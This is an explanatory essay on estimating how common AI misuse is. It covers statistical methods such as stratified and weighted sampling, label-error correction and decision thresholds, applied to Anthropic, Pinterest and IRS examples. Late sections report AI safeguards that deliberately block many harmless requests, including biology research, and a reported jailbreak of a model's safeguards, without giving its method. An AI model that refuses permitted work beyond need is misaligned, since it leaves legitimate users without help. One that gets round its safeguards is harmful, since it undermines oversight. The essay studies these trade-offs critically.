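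The samples also leave out a good deal of use, because they include only people on free or individual paid plans, not Claude's business customers or programs that connect to it directly. The Claude Code sample contains only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, and someone who plans to misuse the tool may be less likely to agree.

Before sharing the results, Anthropic redacted or removed groups containing 4.28% of the conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. These percentages, reported in the appendix, don't measure how common misuse is. They leave out many violations, because Anthropic shared the vast majority of the results that described misuse and, where misuse was the reason for withholding something, withheld only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. They may also include harmless conversations, because Anthropic counted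 every conversation in an affected group, and a group's title doesn't fit all of the conversations in it.

### Millions of banned accounts

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In July, it reported banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. As with YouTube's removals, we can't tell from the count alone whether more people broke the rules.

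Bans also cover more than the misuse most people worry about. Anthropic may close an account for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules about which countries it serves, and the published totals don't separate these reasons. A student who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country could count the same as someone committing fraud. The totals also include some mistakes, since Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

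To turn the count into a rate, one would need to know how many accounts existed during the period, which Anthropic doesn't say on the same page. If there were 300 million, the bans would cover 3.8% of them. If there were 100 million, they would cover 11.4%. (Both totals are invented.)

Even with that number, the share of accounts banned could be very different from the share of people who misuse the assistant. Besides the search-keyword network, Clio found a group of automated accounts that all used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Suppose a few operators had created 90% of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk. With 300 million accounts in total, the other 1.14 million banned accounts would be about 0.4% of the accounts those operators didn't own. Operators who replace each banned account with a new one would also raise the number of bans, so faster enforcement could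 make misuse look more common.

On the same pages, Anthropic changed the unit it counts, which makes the trend unclear. For late 2025, it listed 5,005 "pieces of content" reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For early 2026, it listed 15,079 "reports". One report may contain several files, so the amount reported didn't necessarily triple. About 84% of the newer reports came from matching uploads with known abuse images, and the intent behind those uploads is uncertain, as it is in Facebook's reports.

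### A search through contractors' conversations

Anthropic has also searched about 133 million exchanges for one kind of harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The exchanges took place between May 2025 and April 2026 on platforms where people are paid to give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access.

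Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed everything these people had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for harmful biology. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

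Outside Anthropic's teams and red-teaming, the model flagged one transcript for every 2.1 million exchanges. This is only a rough measure of how rare such flags were, because a transcript can contain many exchanges. Nearly 95% of the 1,197 flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming. A reviewer who received all of them without knowing their source might have thought that hundreds of people were trying to build biological weapons.

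The result doesn't rule out misuse entirely. The model may have missed some conversations, and a clean sample of 30 from the 378 transcripts would still be compatible with about 35 concerning ones in the full set. The result also can't be applied to the public, because the contractors were doing paid work on assigned tasks, while an ordinary user can ask Claude about anything and may have no employer to answer to. The search covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about fraud, hacking or harassment.

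### Why threat reports can't give a rate

Companies also publish reports on the attackers they have caught. These are valuable for learning how attackers work, but the companies choose unusual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company has found. They range from a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations to a network of fake dating apps.

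A list of misuse cases can't show how common misuse is without the total number of users. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. A network might include a few people or several hundred, and the total leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't catch or chose not to write about.

Adding up the cases from different companies wouldn't solve this either. A later edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Two companies could each count the same group, or each see only a harmless-looking part of its work.

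Accounts involved in misuse sometimes belong to victims. Anthropic describes attackers who broke into companies and stole their API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A simple count of accounts involved in misuse would include the account of the company whose key was stolen.

Counts of police referrals have a similar problem. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number depends on how dangerous a user must seem before OpenAI refers them, as well as on how many dangerous people use ChatGPT. If OpenAI lowered that threshold, referrals would rise even if nobody behaved differently.

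### Why public chats and attack tests can't either

Researchers outside the companies often use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations anyone can read and label. But these collections don't represent ordinary use of the main assistants. *Clio* found that WildChat contained many requests for prompts to use with image generators, while LMSYS contained more conversations that tested models' abilities and limits. A rate of rule-breaking calculated from LMSYS would therefore include many people who were only testing the model.

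Anthropic ran into this problem in its pilot with outside researchers. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat because they could check the answers against the real conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, since WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A classifier that works well on public chats could fail on private ones for the same reason.

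Public collections may also miss the people who most want to hide what they're doing. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that might publish the conversation, while a curious person testing the limits has little to lose. These two effects bias the estimated rate of misuse in opposite directions, and a researcher with only the public data can't tell which is larger.

Red-team success rates measure how often attacks work. They don't show how common attacks are, because red-teamers decide how many to make. OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT responds to distress don't involve attacks by users, but they have a similar limitation because the company chose examples likely to produce bad responses. It says the error rates do not represent average traffic. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the October 2025 GPT-5 model met OpenAI's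 standards 92% of the time.

If ChatGPT had failed on 8% of the 0.01% of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would have failed on about eight of every million messages overall, not on 8% of its conversations. The real number may be lower, because the test cases were unusually hard. These failures would be the model's, and they would not show how many users had tried to misuse it.

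### What a small rate means at this scale

Even a very low rate can mean many people when an assistant is widely used. Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users. If 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that is 750,000 people. If one user in 10,000 tries to misuse the assistant, that is 50,000 people. One in a million would be 500 people.

Anthropic's researchers made a similar point about a different harm, that an assistant may distort a user's view of reality. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations* reports that severe cases occur in about one in 1,300 conversations and quotes the researchers as saying that such low rates still produce "meaningful absolute numbers". At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 77,000 severe cases daily.

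A few offenders can also do a lot of damage. The Russian operation in Anthropic's threat report stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a single government agency. A company could therefore be right to spend heavily on catching a few dozen people, even if they are a tiny share of its users.

Safety reviewers can easily spend all their time on the small share of users who misuse an assistant. If 50,000 of 500 million users misused it each week, 100 reviewers could each handle 500 real cases of misuse a week and never see a conversation from any other user.

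## Which sampling designs recover the true rate?

The simplest way to estimate what share of conversations contain violations is to pick some at random, with the same chance for each, and have people read them. The estimate will be right on average, however unusual the flagged queue is. But when violations are rare, this takes a great deal of reading.

### The cost of a simple random sample

If a share p of all conversations are violations and reviewers label n of them, the estimate will fall within this distance of the true rate about 19 times in 20:

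margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Wei and colleagues calculated how many labels different margins require:

| True rate | Within 20% of the rate | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

At 500 labels a day, one moderator would need about three years to label 384,000 conversations. The number is so large because precision depends mainly on how many violations end up in the sample. A margin of 10% takes about 384 of them, and at a rate of 0.1% they are spread among 384,000 conversations. (If the service had only a million conversations in total, 277,000 labels would be enough, because the sample would cover so much of the whole.)

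Facebook had far fewer labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes policy areas where Facebook could get about 1,000 new labels a day and the true rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On many days, reviewers found no violations, so Facebook reported an upper bound that the true rate was unlikely to exceed. With 1,000 random labels a day and no violations, that bound would be about 0.37% after one day and about 0.012% after 30. The team did not pool labels over longer periods, because that could hide a sudden rise.

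### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

Reviewers can label many fewer conversations if they use the filter's flags to divide the conversations into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This is stratified sampling. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the first filter flagged 10,790, of which 800 (7.4%) were violations. The other 989,210 contained 200 violations (0.02%).

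Suppose reviewers label 5,000 conversations from each group and find 371 violations among the flagged ones and one among the unflagged. Pooling the two samples would give a rate of 3.7%, which is 37 times too high. The correct estimate multiplies each group's rate by its share of all conversations:

prevalence = 0.01079 × 7.42% + 0.98921 × 0.02% = 0.08% + 0.02% = 0.1%

This happens to be exactly right, but finding one unflagged violation was partly luck:

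| Violations among the 5,000 unflagged conversations | Chance of this result | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.12% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.14% or more |

Each violation in the flagged sample represents about two in the whole service, while each one in the unflagged sample represents 198. The unflagged group contains a fifth of the violations but accounts for about 98% of the estimate's variance, a measure of random error.

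Most of the labels should therefore go to unflagged conversations, even though reviewers will find almost no violations there. The most efficient split allocates labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(rate × (1 − rate)), where the rate is the group's violation rate. With 10,000 labels, that means about 1,700 flagged conversations and 8,300 unflagged ones. To get within 10% of the true rate, reviewers could label every flagged conversation and about 71,000 unflagged ones. The total of 81,000 is far below 277,000, but reviewers would find only about 14 violations among the unflagged conversations they labeled.

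A poor filter makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still judge random samples from every group. Nobody knows the groups' rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group to estimate them roughly. They tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, with eight groups of comments and 50 pilot labels in each, and calculated that stratifying would save 15 to 42% of the labels. The savings were probably smaller than in the example because attacks were more common in these communities, at 1.5 to 7% of comments, and the classifier had been trained on data from a different community.

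### Unequal chances

A company can also give every item its own chance of selection, with higher chances for riskier items, instead of using two groups. It then has to weight each sampled item by 1 divided by that chance.

A tiny example shows why this works. A service has three posts, two of which are violations, and a moderator picks one post to estimate how many violations there are:

| Post picked | Chance | Estimated number of violations | Chance × estimate |
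|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, violation | 0.5 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 1 |
| C, violation | 0.3 | 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 2, the true number. The estimate from a single pick can be far off, but the average over many picks is right because a violation that is less likely to be picked counts for more when it is.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator averages repeated picks like this one, with every item available for every pick. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is for samples in which no item can appear twice, and it uses each item's chance of being included in the sample.

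Both methods require every post to have a known chance of being picked, and that chance must be greater than zero. If the service had a fourth post that was a violation but that the moderator could never pick, the average estimate would still be 2 when the true number of violations was 3.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from long-running real conversations, calculates every rate from a sample drawn without regard to content. In that sample, 40 of 1,169 usable messages (3.4%) could be answered properly only with some memory of earlier conversations. The researchers then searched the remaining messages and added 364 more of that kind to compare how well models handle them. Pooling the two sets would have given a rate of 26%.

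When some posts have a very small chance of being sampled, a single one can make up most of the estimate. Suppose a company samples half of its high-risk posts, one in 20 medium-risk posts and one in 1,000 low-risk posts, and reviewers find 30, 4 and 1 violations. The estimated total is (30 × 2) + (4 × 20) + (1 × 1,000) = 1,140 violations, and the one low-risk post accounts for 88% of it. If the reviewer had judged that post harmless, the company would have reported 140.

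### How Pinterest measures violations every day

Pinterest, where people save and share images, has used unequal chances in daily production for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who all work there, describe the system. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a particular policy, and it gives each item this weight:

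weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models. The constant lets even the lowest-scoring items enter the sample. New items without a score can get the day's median score. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items.

To calculate the rate, the system divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. It then adds up the results for the violations and divides by the total for the whole sample. Since that chance is proportional to views times score, the views cancel, and each item counts as roughly 1 divided by its score. If a sample contained 20 violations that each scored 0.8 and 980 harmless items that each scored 0.1, violations would make up 2% of the sample. But they would count as 25 and the harmless items as 9,800, so the estimate would be 0.25% of views.

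The risk score affects only which items enter the sample. A language model then labels them from their images and text, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest uses a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterward, it continues to send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Model labels cost about 95% less than human ones. A company that put many items into one prompt would have to deal with the batch effects described earlier. The system also records each sampled item's views by country and part of the site, so Pinterest can use the same sample to answer many questions.

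In three policy areas, sampling by both risk score and views produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a 5 to 6.5% change in the rate from one week to another. Its measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that relied on reports could easily misread the trend.

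Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the results directly. Dobi and colleagues instead published a simulation with 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violations, and samples of 10,000. Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence intervals 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to match that precision.

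The simulation also tested what happens when the score is raised to a higher power, which concentrates the sample further on risky items. The effective sample size in this table is a measure of how much information remains once some items count for much more than others:

| Power of the risk score | Effective sample size from 10,000 labels | Interval width compared with power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 10,000 | 1.85 times |
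| 1 | 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.85 times |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 times |

At a power of 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the estimates were much worse because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated them. Filling a sample with violations is therefore not a good goal in itself.

Risk scores also become less accurate as people change what they post. When the simulated scores became much less informative, the intervals grew 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. With an outdated score, reviewers therefore need more labels to reach the same precision, but the estimate isn't biased.

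### Correcting for wrong labels

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every label is correct. In reality, a labeller (a person or a model) misses some violations and wrongly labels some harmless items:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Moving the terms that contain the true rate to one side gives:

measured rate − false positive rate = (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

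Dividing by the bracket gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

If 100,000 conversations include 100 violations, a labeller with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds 90 of them and wrongly labels about 100 of the 99,900 harmless conversations as violations. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true 0.1%, and about half of the conversations labelled as violations are harmless. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%.

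When violations are rare, the false positive rate affects the measured rate far more than recall does. If this labeller produced no false positives, its missed violations would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it.

Steady errors do less damage to comparisons over time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors multiply any true change by recall minus the false positive rate. With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a rise of 0.4 percentage points would be measured as a rise of 0.3 points.

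#### A correction can make things worse

The correction needs accurate error rates, which are hard to get. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%. It would have been 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged none of the 32, and −1%, which is impossible, if it had flagged two.

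Impossible results occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false positive rate was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a labeller is barely better than chance. For example, with 30% recall and a 20% false positive rate, the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

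For a rare kind of misuse, most of the validation effort should go into checking harmless items. Even if a labeller made no mistakes on 3,000 of them, its false positive rate could still plausibly be 0.1%, enough to double the measured rate in the example above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing validation labels between harmful and harmless items to make the final interval as narrow as possible.

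#### Error rates need a random sample too

As the Bluesky study showed, a labeller's error rates depend on which items researchers use to check it. In the million-conversation example, suppose an AI labeller has 90% recall and wrongly labels 5% of the harmless conversations that the filter flagged, but only 0.01% of the rest. It would label about 1,498 conversations as violations, 900 of them correctly, for a measured rate of 0.15%. The corrected rate depends on where the false positive rate came from:

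| Where the company checked the labeller | False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations only | 5% | −5.7% |
| Unflagged conversations only | 0.01% | 0.155% |
| A probability sample of all conversations | 0.06% | 0.1% |

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for signs of psychological risk in AI conversations, reports that its AI labels agreed with a human's 92.4% of the time. The researchers had deliberately selected the responses they checked, so they do not present this figure as the accuracy on all conversations. A larger validation set would not help if it came from the wrong population. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about its own correction, which assumes that 288 checked answers resemble the 300 target answers.

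In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Claude Haiku's false positive rate varied with a comment's wording. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments that had no words like "you", but 51% of those that had at least four. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, although human ratings showed a slight fall. The standard correction, which uses one false positive rate for all comments, increased the false rise to 2.02 points per level.

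Their alternative is to use the model's scores to set each comment's probability of being chosen for human labeling, then use the human labels to correct the model's predictions. This gives an unbiased estimate of such trends however bad the model is. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that had appeared in Haiku's output.

A safety team could do something similar with the AI labeller in the example, by having people read all 1,498 conversations it labelled as violations and a random sample of the rest. To get within 10% of the true rate, they would need about 38,000 human labels in total, less than half as many as with the original filter. A good model can therefore save a lot of human reading, but people still have to check a random sample of the conversations it labels harmless.

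### Catching offenders and measuring at the same time

Random samples take up time that reviewers could spend on likely violations, and the IRS has the same problem with tax audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate how much people underreport.

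Adaptive Bin Sampling starts with a model that predicts how much each audit would recover. It sorts tax returns into bins by predicted amount, chooses bins with higher predicted amounts more often, then picks a return at random from the chosen bin. Since every return has a known chance of selection, weighting each audited return by the inverse of that chance (Horvitz–Thompson weighting) gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

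The researchers tested it on random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, treating these as the whole population. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The first and third methods in this table did not weight the audits to estimate the overall rate, but used a model's predictions for all returns:

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
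|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random audits. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied a lot. With bias and spread combined, a typical estimate was off by about 25%, compared with 19% for always choosing the highest predictions and 10% for the mixture with some random audits.

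Henderson and colleagues reject the biased methods for many government uses, partly because the law can require unbiased estimates. Averaging over many years also doesn't reduce the bias, and an agency can't measure the bias without a random sample. A safety team that has no such legal duty and needs a rough figure this month might still do better with the mixture.

The IRS has since chosen to keep the two tasks partly separate. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS now uses AI to draw two samples. One has 1,500 returns picked at random within groups, so every return has a chance of being selected. The other has 2,500 returns and focuses on those where an audit would probably change the tax owed the most. Because the random sample is so small, officials expect less certain estimates, especially for particular tax credits, and are looking for ways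 to combine it with data from ordinary targeted audits.

### Sampling users, then their conversations

To measure what share of users break the rules, a company could sample users with equal chances and then examine their conversations.

A company would have to examine all of each sampled user's conversations. If someone broke a rule once in 100 conversations, a reviewer who read ten at random would miss the violation nine times out of ten. The company would also need to sample many users. In the earlier example, 50 of 200,000 users were offenders, and measuring that share to within 10% of its true value would require examining about 177,000 users. Sampling previously flagged accounts more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for it, would reduce the number.

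Sampling users first can also help measure the share of conversations that violate policy. *Design Effect Ratios for Bayesian Survey Models* (2026) uses the standard weight for such two-stage samples, 1 divided by the product of the selection probabilities at each stage. If a company picks one user in 100 at random and then reads a random five of that user's 50 conversations, each conversation had a 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 chance of being read, so it counts as 1,000 conversations in the estimate.

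*Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (2026) describes a design that lets companies avoid unequal weights. They pick users with a chance proportional to how many conversations each has, then read the same number of conversations from each user picked. Someone with 50 conversations is ten times as likely to be picked as someone with five, but once they are picked, each of their conversations is a tenth as likely to be read, so every conversation has the same chance of being read.

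The drawback is that conversations by the same person tend to be similar, so each additional one provides less new information. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) uses the usual adjustment for this:

effective sample size = total ÷ (1 + (number per person − 1) × correlation)

In that study of health workers, plausible correlations between one person's responses were 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, ten conversations from each of 1,000 people give only as much information as about 3,600 unrelated conversations. The loss could be larger for misuse if a few accounts commit most of it.

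*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) shows that an AI company can sample users first and then classify their conversations. The researchers selected heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random comparison group. They ran automatic classifiers on all of the heavy users' conversations but only a random selection of the comparison group's, so an unweighted pooled rate would be misleading.

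Pinterest's system can't yet measure how many users see at least one violation a day. Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage sample for this, but leave it to future work. That number would still differ from the share of users who post violations.

### Sampling when nobody may read the conversations

Privacy rules can remove whole groups of people from a sample. Suppose 40% of users let a company read their conversations, and 0.02% of those conversations are violations, compared with 0.15% of everyone else's. If both groups are equally active, the true rate is about 0.1%, but a sample of only the consenting users would give about 0.02%, however large it was.

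Automatic labelling can bring some of these people back in. For the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers used language models to classify about 1.1 million conversations after software had removed identifying details. According to Harvard, no member of the team saw any user's messages. But the sample left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who weren't logged in, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Those people had no chance of selection, so weighting can't make the sample represent them.

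A company cannot check the labels on conversations that its staff may not read. It could measure the labeller's errors on conversations that users have agreed to share, but it would have to assume that the errors are the same on private ones. Business customers with strict privacy terms could have their own staff label a random sample and report only the totals.

Some systems also limit what the published totals can reveal. Clio, for example, drops small groups of conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google tool with a stronger guarantee called differential privacy, which means the results would be almost the same with or without any one record. Google has since applied it to requests for AI-generated images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

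A standard way to provide this guarantee is to add random noise to each count. If one person may have contributed up to 20 conversations, protecting all of them at a common privacy level typically adds noise of about 28. That hardly matters for a count of 1,000 violations, but it would obscure a count of ten. Strong privacy protection therefore still allows common misuse to be measured in a large sample, but makes very rare misuse much harder to measure.

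### Problems that better sampling can't solve

If a policy is vague, a larger sample only measures reviewers' disagreement more precisely. Suppose 0.05% of posts are clear threats and another 0.05% are jokes that half the reviewers would call threats. The prevalence could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.1%, depending on which of the jokes the policy counts as threats. Dobi and colleagues found that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, daily changes in the measured rate came less from sampling error than from inconsistent decisions and shifts in what people were posting.

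Sampling can't reveal people's intentions either, so it measures violations more easily than misuse. Even with decades of random audits, the IRS can't clearly separate deliberate tax evasion from honest mistakes.

A sample also can't reveal misuse that the labeller doesn't recognise. In part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged none of the defects it was supposed to find. If a labeller never flags anything, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. Human experts also miss things. When the IRS adjusts for income that its examiners probably missed, its estimate of underreported individual income tax rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the agency's usual examiners. GAO reports that the specialists generally identified different possible problems, which the adjustment may still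 leave out.

A random sample is likely to miss the rarest and most dangerous cases. If one conversation in 10 million gave someone real help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 384,000 conversations would have a 96% chance of including none of them. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such cases daily. To find them, the company would have to use filters, tips and investigations.

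## How should reviewers work and decide, given a biased view?

A reviewer who greatly overestimates misuse can still make good decisions about flagged cases, but the overestimate can do much more damage when the reviewer helps write a rule for all users.

Suppose a conversation has a feature that the filters didn't look for and that is five times as common in violations as in harmless conversations. In the final queue of the two-filter example, the odds of a violation were 720 to 500, or 59%. The feature raises them to 3,600 to 500, or 88%. In a random sample, where 0.1% of conversations are violations, the same feature raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%.

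### When the starting rate changes a decision

Whether 88% or 0.5% is enough to justify a sanction depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of a violation, H the harm a sanction would prevent if there is one, and W the harm it would do if there isn't. A sanction does more good than harm on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × W

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > W ÷ (W + H)

If a correct ban prevents three times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes, the threshold for banning is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. A reviewer in the final queue should therefore ban the user, because the probability is 88%. A reviewer who wrongly started from 0.1% would arrive at 0.5% and not ban the user.

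Suppose a manager wants to ban anyone whose conversation has this feature, without a review. Say it appears in half of violations and a tenth of harmless conversations. In the final queue, the rule would apply to 360 violations and 50 harmless conversations, or about one mistake for every seven correct bans. Across all million conversations, it would apply to 500 violations and 99,900 harmless conversations, or about 200 mistakes for every correct ban.

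A wrong belief doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. A reviewer who thinks half of all conversations are violations is wrong by a factor of 500, but in the final queue that reviewer would put the chance of a violation at 83% and still correctly ban the user. Very strong evidence also makes the starting rate less important. If a feature were 10,000 times as common in violations as in other conversations, even a reviewer who started from 0.1% would put the chance at 91%.

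### The case for suspicion

Safety staff could reasonably object that waiting for a 25% probability is reckless when a mistake might kill many people, and for some actions they are right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

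Anthropic gave a similar reason for its biology filter. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company also argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Another argument for suspicion is that misuse may be rare because the safeguards are strict. If a company relaxed them because it had found few attackers, more might come. A manager considering a looser rule should therefore estimate how much misuse there would be under that rule.

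Red-teamers have a different reason to assume an attacker, because their job is to find out what one could do. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. These criteria don't measure how many users are attackers.

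A single red-team result can affect every user. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

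#### Severity belongs in the costs

All of this can justify acting on a small probability, but it doesn't make a particular user more likely to be an attacker. A reviewer who raises their estimate of that probability because the harm would be terrible, and also lowers the threshold for acting, counts the severity twice.

The difference matters most when a company can choose between actions. Suppose a biology request has a 0.5% chance of coming from an attacker, and the company can send it to a weaker model, ban the account as well, or do neither. The costs here are invented:

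| Action | Harm to a harmless user | Harm prevented if the user is an attacker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request to a weaker model | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Also ban the account | 100 | 300 | 25% |

The ban prevents much less harm because the weaker model has already dealt with the dangerous request. At 0.5%, the company should send the request to the weaker model and leave the account open. A reviewer who inflated the probability to 50% would also ban the user, and would be wrong in 199 of every 200 such cases.

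Uncertainty about the rate of attacks is a better reason to raise the probability. If there is a 90% chance that one request in a million is an attack and a 10% chance that one in 1,000 is, the average is about one in 9,900. That is about 100 times the more likely rate, and the calculation doesn't depend on how bad an attack would be.

#### What the safety margin cost users

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). If 5% of sessions had one, and one session in 10,000 involved real misuse, then at least 499 of every 500 affected sessions were harmless. (The misuse rate is invented.)

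The burden probably fell mainly on people in a few fields. A programmer might never notice the biology filter. But after the August update greatly reduced biology fallbacks, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research.

Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected their answer. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in developing advanced language models. It later made them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". When a safeguard is hidden, a user may get a worse answer without knowing to complain or try another tool, and the company loses a chance to learn about a false alarm.

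### Why successful appeals don't count wrongful bans

Bans can do more harm than fallbacks, and the number that Anthropic reverses on appeal may look like a count of its mistakes. The figures come from Anthropic's reports for the two periods:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,000 | 42,000 |
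| Reversals as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

In 2026, there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans. Some people who had done nothing wrong may have opened another account, moved to a competitor or assumed an appeal was pointless. Staff may also have rejected some appeals that should have succeeded. But some reversals may have been second chances for people who had broken a rule.

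These possibilities lead to very different estimates of the number of wrongful bans. If only one in five wrongly banned users appealed, and staff recognised half of those mistakes, 42,000 reversals would imply 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of all bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed successfully, but half of the reversals were second chances, there would have been 21,000 wrongful bans, or 0.18%.

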